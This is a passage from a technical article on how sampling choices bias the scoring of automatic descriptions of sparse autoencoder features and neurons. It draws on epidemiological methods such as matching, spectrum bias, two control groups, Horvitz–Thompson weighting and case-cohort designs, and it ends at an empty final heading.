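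Another method is to search the text directly. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) use similarity to find "close negative sentences". They argue that automatic explanations tend to be too broad and to overlook features with several meanings. They found that close negatives were more effective at proving explanations wrong and exposed biases in existing methods. They also changed how explainers write descriptions, by dividing each one into components and revising it repeatedly through a branching search. The components let a researcher see which part of a description a foil contradicts. For the "bank" feature, a sentence about a river bank would count against a description that specified the word but not its sense.

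#### How much scores fall

In November 2026, Delisle and Tan published scores for the same descriptions against both random and hard negatives. They used SAEs trained on eight language models and took 100 random features from each. For each feature, they gave the explainer up to ten top examples, plus five from each quarter of the feature's range of nonzero activations. The scorer then rated up to 50 new passages that activated the feature and up to 50 that did not. The inactive passages were either random or, for the harder test, passages that activated a feature with a similar decoder direction.

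Two language models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small, took turns as explainer and scorer. The score is the probability that the scorer rates an activating passage above an inactive one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Model containing the features | Qwen explains: random | Qwen explains: hard | Mistral explains: random | Mistral explains: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
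| Pythia-160M | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

Scores were lower against hard negatives for every model, by an average of 0.12 when Qwen wrote the descriptions and 0.08 when Mistral did. These drops removed about 39% of the apparent advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5, for Qwen's descriptions and about 30% for Mistral's.

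The difference between models also nearly disappeared when hard negatives replaced random passages. Against random passages, descriptions of Gemma-2-9B features scored 0.08 higher than descriptions of GPT-2 features when Qwen wrote them, and 0.06 higher when Mistral did. One possible reason is that Gemma's SAE has over four times as many features as GPT-2's, but both allow the same number to be active at once. Gemma's features are therefore active less often and may be more specific, which would make random passages easier to reject without making hard negatives any easier.

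#### When the verdict changes

The choice of foils can also affect which of two methods looks better. Delisle and Tan mainly studied *massive activations*, unusually large values in a few positions of a model's internal state. These values can make a single direction account for nearly all the variation in that state, and many of an SAE's most influential features then serve to reconstruct that direction. Their proposed *bypass* removes the direction before SAE training and adds it back afterwards. They compared descriptions of the 100 most influential features from standard and bypass SAEs.

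| Model | Explainer | Random: standard | Random: bypass | Hard: standard | Hard: bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Qwen | 0.470 | 0.727 | 0.411 | 0.633 |
| GPT-2 | Mistral | 0.665 | 0.715 | 0.629 | 0.619 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen | 0.521 | 0.722 | 0.509 | 0.629 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral | 0.586 | 0.699 | 0.625 | 0.621 |

The bypass improved the scores in all four rows when the comparison examples were random passages. With hard negatives, it still scored higher when Qwen wrote the descriptions, but slightly lower when Mistral did, by 0.010 and 0.004. Those differences are too small to conclude that standard SAEs were better. A researcher who had used only Mistral's descriptions and hard negatives would have seen no benefit from the bypass.

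In the last row, the standard SAE scored higher against hard negatives than against random ones, which shows that negatives chosen to be hard are not always harder. Delisle and Tan chose the hard negatives by how similar the features' decoder directions were. Features that jointly reconstruct one dominant direction may have similar decoders without having similar meanings, in which case a reader would not see their passages as near misses.

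#### What the scores leave out

As with the legal-text feature, error rates measured on hard negatives do not apply to the corpus. Suppose a scorer tests the description "the word *bank*" on 50 activating contexts and 50 about river banks. The description fits all 100, so its measured precision is 0.5. In the corpus its precision is 0.88, because the feature activates on 500 contexts and only 70 others contain the word. The river-bank contexts therefore make the description look much worse than it is, which is the opposite of the error that random foils caused for "finance".

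Whether 0.88 is good enough depends on how the description will be used. "The word *bank*" may be enough for someone skimming thousands of features, but someone who plans to switch the feature off and wants to know whether this will affect text about rivers needs the more exact description.

### Matching and overmatching

Researchers can also match each activating input with an inactive one that shares some property, such as its topic, source or length. Doll and Hill matched patients in this way by sex and age. Matching on source would help in the earlier example of mixed forum posts and encyclopedia passages, where question marks seemed related to a feature only because both were more common in forum posts.

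The drawback of matching is that the matched trait can no longer appear in the description. *Methodological issues of confounding in analytical epidemiologic studies* notes that investigators cannot assess a matching factor as a risk factor for the disease. Doll and Hill's data can't show whether men are more likely than women to get lung cancer, because they chose a comparison group with the same proportion of men as the lung cancer patients. Similarly, an explainer whose comparison examples all have the same topic as the activating examples will leave the topic out of its description, even if the feature responds to it.

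Matching alone does not remove confounding. *Causal Diagrams* explains that matching in case-control studies is meant to make the analysis more efficient, and that it can introduce a selection bias, which investigators have to remove by adjusting for the matched factors. *Thrombosis after Travel* discusses a study of blood clots that used the patients' partners as controls. Couples tend to travel together, so the controls' travel habits resembled the patients' more than the general population's did. A simple comparison of the two groups would have understated the effect of travel, so the investigators corrected for this in their analysis.

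*Overmatching* occurs when investigators match on something too closely tied to the exposure. Suppose a feature responds to finance in general but activates on only some of the financial text in a corpus. A researcher pairs each of 100 activating passages with an inactive passage from the same document. All the activating passages are about finance, but so are 95 of the inactive ones, because documents tend to keep to one subject. An explainer who compared 100% with 95% would probably dismiss finance and look for something else. If the inactive passages had been chosen at random from the corpus, only about 3% would have been about finance.

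Comparing within pairs gives the right direction for the effect of finance, but only five of the 100 pairs provide any information about it. In those five, only the activating passage is about finance, while in the other 95, both passages are. All five would point in the same direction by chance about one time in 16. *The curse of dimensionality* describes this loss of statistical power in studies where nearly everyone in a matched set has the same exposure. It adds that such matching is a mistake when the matching factor has little effect on the disease.

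The closest possible match for a passage is the same passage with different tokens marked. EleutherAI used this comparison in fuzzing, where the scorer judges whether the marks in a passage fall on the activating tokens. For each tenth of a feature's activation range, EleutherAI took seven activating passages, marked five correctly, and marked randomly chosen non-activating tokens in the other two. Moving the marks doesn't change a passage's topic, style or source, so a topic-based explanation such as "finance" gives the scorer little help.

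In EleutherAI's experiment, however, scorers almost completely failed to recognise the wrongly marked passages. EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for the language model doing the scoring. If so, a low score on a closely matched test may reflect weaknesses in the scorer as well as in the description.

Comparing two collections of text has the opposite weakness, because the collections usually differ in many ways at once. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests supposed "reasoning" features. If the evidence for these features is that they are more active on reasoning text than on other text, it has this weakness.

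### Using two control groups

In epidemiology, controls should have the same exposure rate as the population that produced the cases, but this is often hard to check. One solution is to recruit a second control group and see whether the results change.

Dantas, Ximenes and colleagues (2007), in *Selection bias*, used two control groups in a study of tuberculosis in Recife, Brazil. They wanted to know whether a second dose of BCG, a tuberculosis vaccine usually given to babies, protected schoolchildren. Each dose tends to leave a scar on the upper arm, so they could estimate the number of doses by counting scars. The first control group came from people attending the health units that the patients had used for routine care, and the second came from the patients' neighbourhoods.

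| | Tuberculosis patients | Health-unit controls | Neighbourhood controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 169 | 551 | 477 |
| Share with two scars | 55.6% | 67.3% | 55.3% |
| Estimated protection from the second dose | | 39% | 8% |
| 95% interval | | 2% to 62% | −77% to 52% |

The second dose seemed to prevent more than a third of cases when the controls came from health units, but to do very little when they came from the neighbourhood. All the health units offered the vaccine, so people who attended them had more opportunities to receive it. Dantas and colleagues checked whether sex, income, employment, household goods or contact with tuberculosis could explain the difference between the control groups, but adjusting for these barely changed the results.

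The two estimates of protection have wide, overlapping intervals, so they could not settle the matter. Two other findings were more informative. Dantas and colleagues compared the control groups directly and found that the odds of having had two doses were about 1.75 times as high in the health-unit group (interval 1.34 to 2.28). A randomised trial of the second dose had also produced results consistent with the neighbourhood estimate.

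In *Population versus hospital controls for case-control studies on cancers in Chinese hospitals*, Li, Zhang and Holman (2011) found much closer agreement between the two control groups. They compared 540 cancer patients in Shenyang with 540 outpatients from the same hospital and with 540 residents chosen from household registers. The odds ratio for drinking green tea every day was 0.77 with the outpatients as controls and 0.78 with the residents. The control groups were similar on 15 of the 16 factors examined. Fewer outpatients than residents were overweight, but one difference in 16 is about what chance would produce, and the study could not show which group was more typical of the population.

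#### Applying this to features

A researcher auditing a feature's description has an advantage over Dantas and colleagues because the source population, the corpus, is available. The researcher can check a set of foils by counting how often the concept occurs in it and in a random sample of the corpus. Finance appears in 3% of the example corpus but in every foil about loans and shares. Those foils break the epidemiological rule that controls should represent the source population, so they cannot show how strongly finance is associated with activation. They can still be used to test whether "finance" is too broad.

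The auditor can also compare the two sets of foils with each other, as Dantas and colleagues compared their control groups. If an explainer describes one set as text about rivers and the other as text about money, that difference alone could account for two conflicting descriptions of the feature.

Agreement between two comparison sets is reassuring only if the sets are likely to have different biases. Hospital outpatients and people on a household register are recruited in quite different ways, which makes the agreement between their green tea results more convincing. But two sets of comparison examples from English Wikipedia could agree perfectly without revealing that the "bank" feature ignores German.

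A description that does well against random inputs but badly against near misses is probably too broad, and the auditor should find out how common those near misses are in the corpus. If a description does well against near misses but badly against random inputs, the near misses may differ from the activating examples in some other way that makes them easy to reject, as river banks do for "finance". The description may also name something common in the corpus but missing from the near misses. For example, "English" would get a perfect score against German near misses but fail on 90% of random text.

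## Why scoring on the same kind of sample hides the error

Researchers usually test a description on new passages, where a mistaken description should score badly. But the scorer often receives the same kind of sample as the explainer did: strongly activating passages, sometimes mixed with random text. In the football-and-chess example, an explainer given only top examples would describe the feature as "chess", and a scorer given other top examples would find that "chess" fits them all. Testing on new passages can reveal an error peculiar to one sample, but not an error that recurs in every sample chosen the same way.

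A feature's description works like a diagnostic test for activation. The test is positive when an input contains the described concept, and the recorded activation shows whether that result was right. A description can look much better on selected inputs than on the inputs it is meant to cover, just as a medical test can look much better on carefully chosen patients than on the people doctors use it for.

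### Spectrum bias

Changing the ratio of active to inactive inputs does not affect recall or specificity if the inputs within each group are a random sample, but choosing unusual inputs within a group changes both. In medicine, this effect is called *spectrum bias*. A test looks better when researchers evaluate it on the sickest patients and the healthiest controls, because both are easy to classify. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, cite a review of 184 studies in which case-control designs overstated performance threefold compared with designs that recruited ill and healthy people together.

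Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced the bias in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*. They took 856 blood samples from a survey of residents in Tirschenreuth, Germany, after the first wave of COVID-19. They determined the right answer for each sample by measuring how well it stopped a safer stand-in for the coronavirus from infecting cells. They then checked several antibody tests against these answers, weighting the results to represent the whole survey.

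Next, they dropped the 241 samples with intermediate results in the infection experiment and repeated the analysis on the 615 clear ones. They had set the exclusion rule beforehand and ran the comparison only once.

| Antibody test | Sensitivity, all samples | Sensitivity, clear samples | Specificity, all samples | Specificity, clear samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
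| In-house test (IgG antibodies) | 89.2% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

The tests had not changed, but YHLO now seemed to miss 4% of positive samples instead of 15%. The gap between the most and least sensitive tests in the table shrank from 12 percentage points to 4, and the two Roche tests swapped places. Spectrum bias can therefore distort comparisons between tests as well as make each one look better than it is. The figures for the clear samples were close to those the manufacturers had reported, probably because early developers had relied on blood from patients with obvious illness.

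In this analogy, the top examples are the sickest patients. Scoring a description only on them leaves out the weaker activations, where it is most likely to fail. The analogy fits the controls less well, because healthy volunteers don't represent the people doctors test, while randomly drawn inactive inputs do represent the corpus and so give the correct specificity. But as with the legal-text description, a description can have excellent specificity and still have low precision.

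Pavlou and colleagues advise researchers to keep ambiguous test results and report them separately. For a feature, a researcher could report recall separately for weak, medium and strong activations.

### Rating top examples measures only recall

A common way to check a description is to show people the most strongly activating inputs and ask whether it fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues wrote this procedure as a formula. Let *a*ᵢ be 1 if input *i* is among the top activations and 0 otherwise, and let *c*ᵢ be 1 if most raters see the concept in that input. The score is:

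score = Σ *a*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / Σ *a*ᵢ = recall

Wherever *a*ᵢ is 0, the product is 0 too, so those inputs can't affect the score. This is why "animal" scored as well as "pet" for the neuron that activates on pets, and "picture" would too. Making a description broader never lowers this score, so a researcher who uses it to choose between explainers will tend to favor those that give vaguer descriptions.

The method is popular partly because it is cheap. Raters judge only a few inputs instead of a full collection, in which most inputs don't contain the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study that had used a more reliable measure. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) later reported one that used a corrected sample.

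### Testing the scoring methods

A reliable score should fall when someone replaces the correct description with one that is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests and applied them to 18 scoring methods, or metrics. They began with the correct concept labels for *n* inputs, *m* of which contained the concept, and changed them at random:

- In the *missing-labels test*, each 1 becomes 0 with probability 1/2, so about *m*/2 labels remain.
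- In the *extra-labels test*, each 0 becomes 1 with probability *m*/(*n* − *m*), so the number of labels roughly doubles.

They then calculated the change in score:

Δ*s* = *s*(activations, changed labels) − *s*(activations, correct labels)

The change counts as detected if Δ*s* is below −0.001, where scores run from 0 to 1. To pass, a metric must detect the change more than 90% of the time in both tests, for real neurons and for simulated ideal neurons whose activations match a concept exactly. The real neurons came from eight settings that covered image and language models.

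Five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of inputs with both the concept and the activation, divided by the number with either. AUPRC summarises precision across all levels of recall. The table gives the results for real neurons, with four of the failing metrics first. AUC is the probability that a scorer rates a random active input above a random inactive one.

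| Metric | Noticed missing labels | Noticed extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |

The two correlation rows use the same formula on different inputs. For *top-and-random sampling*, Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 inputs from the 0.2% with the highest activations and another 25 at random from the whole collection. The 60.3% average for extra labels under this method combines two very different results. In the two settings that used bird photographs, where every concept appeared in at least 5% of the images, the metric detected extra labels 93–94% of the time. In the other six, it detected them 45–51% of the time, about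 the rate expected by chance.

A metric can pass these tests and still be bad. Cosine similarity passed, but adding the same constant to every activation made it almost useless for identifying correct descriptions. For neurons in hidden layers, Oikarinen and colleagues had no independent way to know the correct concept, so they used the one with the highest IoU. This favored IoU and F1, since F1 always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU.

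Random extra labels also only stand in for a real broader concept. As a check, Oikarinen and colleagues replaced each image category with the next broader one in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. They describe the results as essentially identical, and the same metrics did fail, but some percentages changed considerably. Top-and-random correlation detected the broader category for 70% of neurons, compared with 47% for random labels, and balanced accuracy detected it for 65%, compared with none. A real broader category can be many times as common as the original, rather than just twice as common, which probably makes the error easier to detect.

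### Why top-and-random sampling misses broad descriptions

Suppose a feature and its concept both occur in 0.1% of inputs, and a description is twice too broad, so it also fits another 0.1%. The 25 top inputs can't reveal the error, because they all activate the feature and fit the description. The 25 random inputs contain an average of only 25 × 0.001 = 0.025 wrongly labelled ones. The chance of finding at least one is:

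1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁵ ≈ 2.5%

This simple calculation closely matches what Oikarinen and colleagues found when they simulated ideal neurons.

| Share of inputs containing the concept | Wrongly labelled inputs expected among 25 | Chance of at least one | Simulations in which the score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 0.25 | 22.2% | 22.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.025 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.0025 | 0.25% | 0.1% |

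If a concept appears in 0.1% of inputs, a researcher would need about 3,000 random inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake.

Even when a mistake appears in the sample, it lowers the score too little. Across all inputs, the correlation between a rare yes-or-no feature and its description is roughly √(recall × precision). A description that matches every active input and an equal number of inactive ones has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its correlation is about 0.71. If the same description mislabels one input in a sample of 25 active and 25 inactive inputs, its correlation in that sample is still 0.96.

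#### Choosing between known descriptions

Oikarinen and colleagues also used neurons whose meaning they already knew, such as the final neurons of an image classifier, each of which represents one category. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate description, then measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. Correlation averaged 0.877 with all inputs and 0.661 with top-and-random sampling, close to the 0.672 for recall.

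Two versions of the experiment show where the loss comes from. The first used 1,000 image categories, and the second added 400 broader ones, both as neurons and as candidate descriptions.

| Metric | Original categories | With broader categories added |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.999 | 0.083 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 0.999 | 0.437 |
| AUC | 0.997 | 0.714 |
| Correlation, all inputs | over 0.999 | 0.940 |

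All four metrics were nearly perfect when the wrong descriptions named separate categories. Top-and-random sampling became unreliable when some of the wrong descriptions were broader or narrower versions of the right one. An explainer's wrong descriptions are often too broad or too narrow because it bases them on real activating passages.

#### An early example

The problem had already appeared in the first large set of automatic explanations, which OpenAI released in May 2023. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. Each score came from ten passages, five with top activations for that neuron and five random.

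To measure precision, Huang and colleagues had a language model write 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put them into sentences. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether the explanation covered it. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. For example, OpenAI's explanation of one neuron was "years, specifically four-digit years", but the neuron activated on "1959" in one sentence and not on "2003" in another.

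Huang and colleagues illustrate the cause with an invented neuron that activates only on "2000" but whose explanation is "2000 and 2001". If 0.1% of passages contain "2001", a sample of five random passages has about a 0.5% chance of including it, so the explanation will almost always get a perfect score.

They also report a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and OpenAI's score. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 300 explanations had OpenAI scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range shrinks most correlations. Recall is low partly because they counted any activation above zero, however weak. A list of invented phrases gives rare and common phrases similar weight, so the precision figure may not match precision in ordinary text.

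#### The case for oversampling top examples

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain that OpenAI used this kind of sample because neurons activate so rarely that random text seldom gives a representative sample of their activations. If a feature is active on 0.1% of inputs, 50 random inputs would include no activations 95% of the time, leaving nothing to correlate with the predictions. It would take about 25,000 random inputs to find 25 active ones. Because each prediction by a large language model costs money, it makes sense to choose active inputs deliberately.

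But researchers then have to correct for the sampling, as in a case-control study. Oikarinen and colleagues note that the metric would pass the extra-labels test with an appropriate correction.

### Balanced scores can hide low precision

Many scorers now use equal numbers of active and inactive inputs and report balanced accuracy or AUC. When a description gives only yes-or-no answers, the two metrics are equal, and both barely fall if the description of a rare feature becomes too broad.

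Oikarinen and colleagues derived that, for an ideal neuron active on a share γ of inputs, doubling the number of inputs labelled positive lowers balanced accuracy by γ / [2(1 − γ)]. This drop approaches zero as γ does, while F1 falls by a third whatever the value of γ. A detection test with 100 inactive passages would usually miss the drop in balanced accuracy for a rarely active neuron, because it can measure specificity only in steps of 0.01.

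The drop is real, though, and whether a metric detects it depends on the threshold. For one image classifier, balanced accuracy detected extra labels for 23% of neurons at the usual threshold of 0.001 but for almost all of them at 0.0001, because its score drops too little when labels are added. Top-and-random correlation detected extra labels for fewer than 50% of neurons at both thresholds, because a top-and-random sample usually doesn't contain them.

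Both recent studies below use balanced scores. Delisle and Tan tested descriptions on activating passages from every quarter of the activation range, which protects against spectrum bias, but they reported AUC. Their separate test with hard negatives compensates for this to some extent. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes a smaller test, with four active and four inactive contexts for each of 1,000 features. Its score for each feature is:

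score = 2 × recall × specificity / (recall + specificity)

This score resembles F1 but uses specificity instead of precision. The difference matters for the legal-text feature, whose description has a precision of 0.09. With randomly drawn contexts, that description would still get a perfect score 63% of the time. Averaging over 1,000 features reduces random error but doesn't correct the inflated scores of broad descriptions.

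Balanced scores can also hide descriptive collision, where many features share one description. McCann proposes dividing a description's detection score by the number of features that share it. For the 30 features labelled "finance", a score of 0.9 would become 0.03. This correction needs no new judgments, but it would also penalise accurate labels for features that respond to the same thing. McCann treats collision as a separate problem from descriptions that fit too much text.

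### Generated inputs favour narrow descriptions

Some researchers avoid the shortage of examples by having a model generate inputs that fit a description. They compare the feature's activations on these with its activations on an ordinary dataset. This can expose a description that is too broad, because many of the generated inputs won't activate the feature. But it often fails to expose one that is too narrow.

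Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on pictures of pets and 0 on everything else, and pets appear in 0.1% of ordinary pictures. One common score is the *mean activation difference*, the average activation on inputs generated from the description minus the average on ordinary inputs. The score is 1 − 0.001 = 0.999 for both "dog" and "pet". The neuron's response to cats barely affects the score for "dog", because cats are rare in ordinary pictures.

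The labels are also incomplete. Researchers treat the ordinary pictures as examples without the concept, although some of them contain dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this is a natural instance of the missing-labels test. A metric that fails the test has an advantage here because the unlabelled dogs hardly change its score, whereas F1 would count activations on them as failures of the description. But the same insensitivity prevents the metric from penalising "dog" for leaving out cats. On real neurons, mean activation difference detected missing labels only 60% of the time.

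One remedy, used by Huang and colleagues, is to measure precision on generated inputs and recall on real ones, then combine the two. Another is to have a model check every input for the concept, including the ordinary ones. Oikarinen and colleagues also combined pairs of metrics that fail in opposite directions, and several pairs passed both tests on ideal neurons.

### Good scores without reading the description

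The way researchers build a test can reveal the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for simple rules that could score well using only how the test was built.

OpenAI's top-and-random files list the five top passages first. For 400 neurons, a rule that used only this order had a correlation of 0.227 with the true activations. GPT-4, using the explanations, managed 0.160. The reason is that a correlation over all the tokens in several passages has two parts:

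*r* = *r*_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + *r*_b η η̂

The first part rewards predicting which tokens within a passage have higher activations, and the second rewards predicting which passages do. Here *r*_w and *r*_b are the correlations within and between passages, η² is the share of variation in the true activations that lies between passages, and η̂ is the same quantity as η, computed for the predictions. If a scorer gives every token in a passage the same value, η̂ is 1 and the first part is zero. Its maximum score is then η, which was 0.288 for these neurons. A description that identifies only the general subject of the top passages could therefore outscore GPT-4's predictions without identifying which tokens activate the neuron.

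Chen found a different clue in fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia. The software marks only the stronger activations in activating passages, but it bases the number of marks in non-activating passages on all activations, including weak ones. Non-activating passages therefore had an average of 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 for activating ones. A rule that counted marks, and used information about how many the software gave to non-activating passages, had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that read the descriptions had 0.838. On 500 new features, a rule without that information still scored higher than the language models, 0.902 to 0.844.

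The language models may not have been using the clue. The two that Chen examined showed no sign of counting marks, and the one Chen retested without the clues got the same score. Chen concludes that the level of a score reveals little about the explanation, but did not find that published rankings of features were wrong.

Chen recommends reporting each score alongside the best score a rule can achieve without the explanation, and repeating the test with explanations shuffled between features. On ordinary passages cut at random points, one scorer's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when given the right explanations, and 0.013 when given shuffled ones.

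## Correcting the estimates with known sampling rates

A score calculated directly from a top-and-random or balanced sample describes that sample, not the corpus. If researchers know each input's chance of being sampled, they can weight the same labels to produce estimates for the corpus. Survey statisticians and epidemiologists have long used such weighting, along with sampling designs that make the estimates more precise.

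### How weighting works

To estimate how many contexts in a corpus contain legal text, the researcher adds up the sampling weights of the sampled contexts that do. *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data* (2023) gives the formula:

estimated total = Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is 1/πᵢ, πᵢ is the chance that input *i* enters the sample, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for legal text and 0 for other text. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Input *i* adds *y*ᵢ/πᵢ to the sum with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds exactly *y*ᵢ. The estimated total is therefore right on average, provided that every input has some chance of selection. Dividing one estimated total by another gives precision, recall or specificity.

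Taking only the top examples breaks that condition, because each input's chance of selection is then either one or zero. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) discusses the same problem for people who check a language model's labels by reading the largest texts first. Without further assumptions, no estimator can give an unbiased total for the texts they leave unread. A researcher can still read all the top examples, giving each a weight of 1, but also has to read a random sample of the rest.

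Epidemiologists seldom know the exact chances of selection, and having to estimate them can weaken the correction. *Non-random sampling leads to biased estimates of transcriptome association* reports a simulated genetic study in which selective sampling produced an average relative bias of 73.6%. Weighting by the true chances of selection reduced the bias to 24.4%, while estimated weights reduced it only to 44.5%.

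An auditor can use exact weights, because software has recorded every one of the feature's activations and the auditor chooses every sampling rate. But even with exact weights, the earlier sample with 100 controls couldn't give a reliable estimate, and EleutherAI's detection test used fewer, with only twenty random non-activating examples for each feature.

### Designs that put the labels where they matter

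Drawing contexts uniformly from the whole corpus would avoid the need for weights, but would take far too many labels. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) shows that the number needed to measure a classifier's recall grows in inverse proportion to how common the positive class is. The same reasoning applies to the precision of a description, with the concept in place of the positive class:

number of labels = *P*(1 − *P*) / (*e*² × *f*)

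Here *P* is the precision, *e* is the standard error the researcher will accept, and *f* is the share of contexts that contain the concept. For legal text, with *P* at 0.09, *f* at 0.01 and *e* at 0.01, the formula gives about 82,000.

*Stratified sampling* needs fewer labels. The researcher divides the corpus into groups, or strata, and draws a random sample from each at its own rate. If the researcher labels *n* of the *N* contexts in a stratum, each labelled context has a weight of *N*/*n*. Neyman showed in 1934 that a fixed number of labels gives the most precise estimate of a total when each stratum's share is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its values. A stratum whose contexts nearly all have the same answer therefore needs few labels for its size.

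#### Two-phase sampling

The best strata often come from a cheap measurement. In *two-phase sampling*, investigators take a cheap measurement on everyone and use the results to decide who gets the expensive one. Noma, Misumi and Tanaka (2023), in *Risk Ratio and Risk Difference Estimation in Case-cohort Studies*, tested this on records of 3,915 children with Wilms' tumour, a kidney cancer. Pathologists at local hospitals had classified every tumour before a central laboratory made the definitive diagnosis. The local pathologists missed nearly 30% of the tumours with an unfavourable cell type and wrongly assigned about 2% of the others to that type.

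Noma and colleagues treated the central diagnosis as if it were available only for a sample. They included all 603 children who had relapsed within three years, then drew 800 children from the whole group, oversampling those whose local diagnosis was unfavourable. Over 10,000 simulated samples, the weighted estimates centred on a risk ratio of about 2.6 for the unfavourable type, the same as in the full records.

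They also tried *calibrated weights*, which are adjusted so that weighted totals in the sample match known totals for the whole population. This reduced the spread of the estimates by 40% for tumour stage, which was known for every child, but by less than 2% for the central diagnosis. An auditor who knows every activation should expect something similar, because activation totals can't replace labels showing which examples contain the concept.

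#### The case-cohort design

A *case-cohort* study uses a random sample of all participants, called the *subcohort*, as the comparison group, and adds the cases that the sample missed. *The Childhood Acute Illness and Nutrition (CHAIN) network nested case-cohort study protocol* describes one such study of deaths among children in Africa and South Asia. The investigators drew a random 24% of the enrolled children, 658 survivors and 109 who had died, and added the other 241 deaths. Since they included every death, each death has a weight of 1, while each sampled survivor represents about four enrolled survivors.

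Because the subcohort doesn't depend on the outcome, investigators can reuse it for other outcomes. Similarly, if an explainer has labelled 30 of an SAE's features "finance", a researcher could label 10,000 random contexts for finance once and use them to check all 30. A sample of the same size labelled for legal text would contain about 100 legal contexts, enough to estimate how common legal text is with a relative standard error of about 10%. With a recall of 0.90, the estimated precision of the example description would be 0.09, give or take 0.01.

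Reusing the random sample has a practical drawback. *A method making fewer assumptions gave the most reliable estimates* warns that differences between batches may cause problems if investigators measure exposures for different diseases at different times. Similar problems could arise if one language model labelled the random sample and a newer one labelled a feature's active contexts.

### Sampling images with the help of a cheap model

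*Beyond Top Activations* (final version 2026), by Oikarinen, Yan, Kulkarni and Weng, applies weighting to explanations of neurons in image networks. The researchers wanted to know the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept across all 50,000 images in a collection. Paying people to label every image would have cost about $600 per neuron-description pair.

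The correlation is an average of products:

*r* = (1/*N*) Σ *ā*ᵢ*c̄*ᵢ

where *ā*ᵢ is the activation on image *i* and *c̄*ᵢ is its concept label, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Some images contribute much more to the sum than others. The most efficient design draws each image with probability proportional to the size of its contribution, |*ā*ᵢ*c̄*ᵢ|, but this requires the labels that the study is meant to collect. The researchers therefore used guesses from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of text matches an image, and mixed the resulting distribution with a uniform one:

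*q*(*x*) = 0.8 × *q*_SigLIP(*x*) + 0.2 × *p*(*x*)

Each sampled image gets a weight of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) = 1/*N* is the chance of drawing it uniformly. The uniform part gives every image a chance of selection, even if SigLIP wrongly rates it as irrelevant. It also caps the weights at 1/0.2 = 5, so no single image can dominate the estimate.

#### Combining unreliable ratings

The raters, whom the researchers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw a description with 15 images and selected those that showed the concept. They were wrong about 23% of the time. Instead of taking a majority vote, the researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the concept was present. If *k* of *m* raters say yes, each has an error rate η, and the probability before any votes is β, then:

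P(concept | votes) = β(1 − η)ᵏη^(*m*−*k*) / [β(1 − η)ᵏη^(*m*−*k*) + (1 − β)ηᵏ(1 − η)^(*m*−*k*)]

One version of the method sets β at 0.05 for every image, and the other takes it from SigLIP. With β at 0.05, η at 0.23 and three raters, the results differ sharply from those of a majority vote.

| Raters who say yes | Majority vote | Probability that the concept is present |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Present | 0.66 |
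| 2 | Present | 0.15 |
| 1 | Absent | 0.02 |
| 0 | Absent | 0.001 |

When two of three raters say an image shows a rare concept, it is more likely that those two are wrong than that the concept is present and the third rater missed it. Majority voting would count the image as fully positive, while the Bayesian method counts it as 0.15 of a positive example.

#### Savings and results

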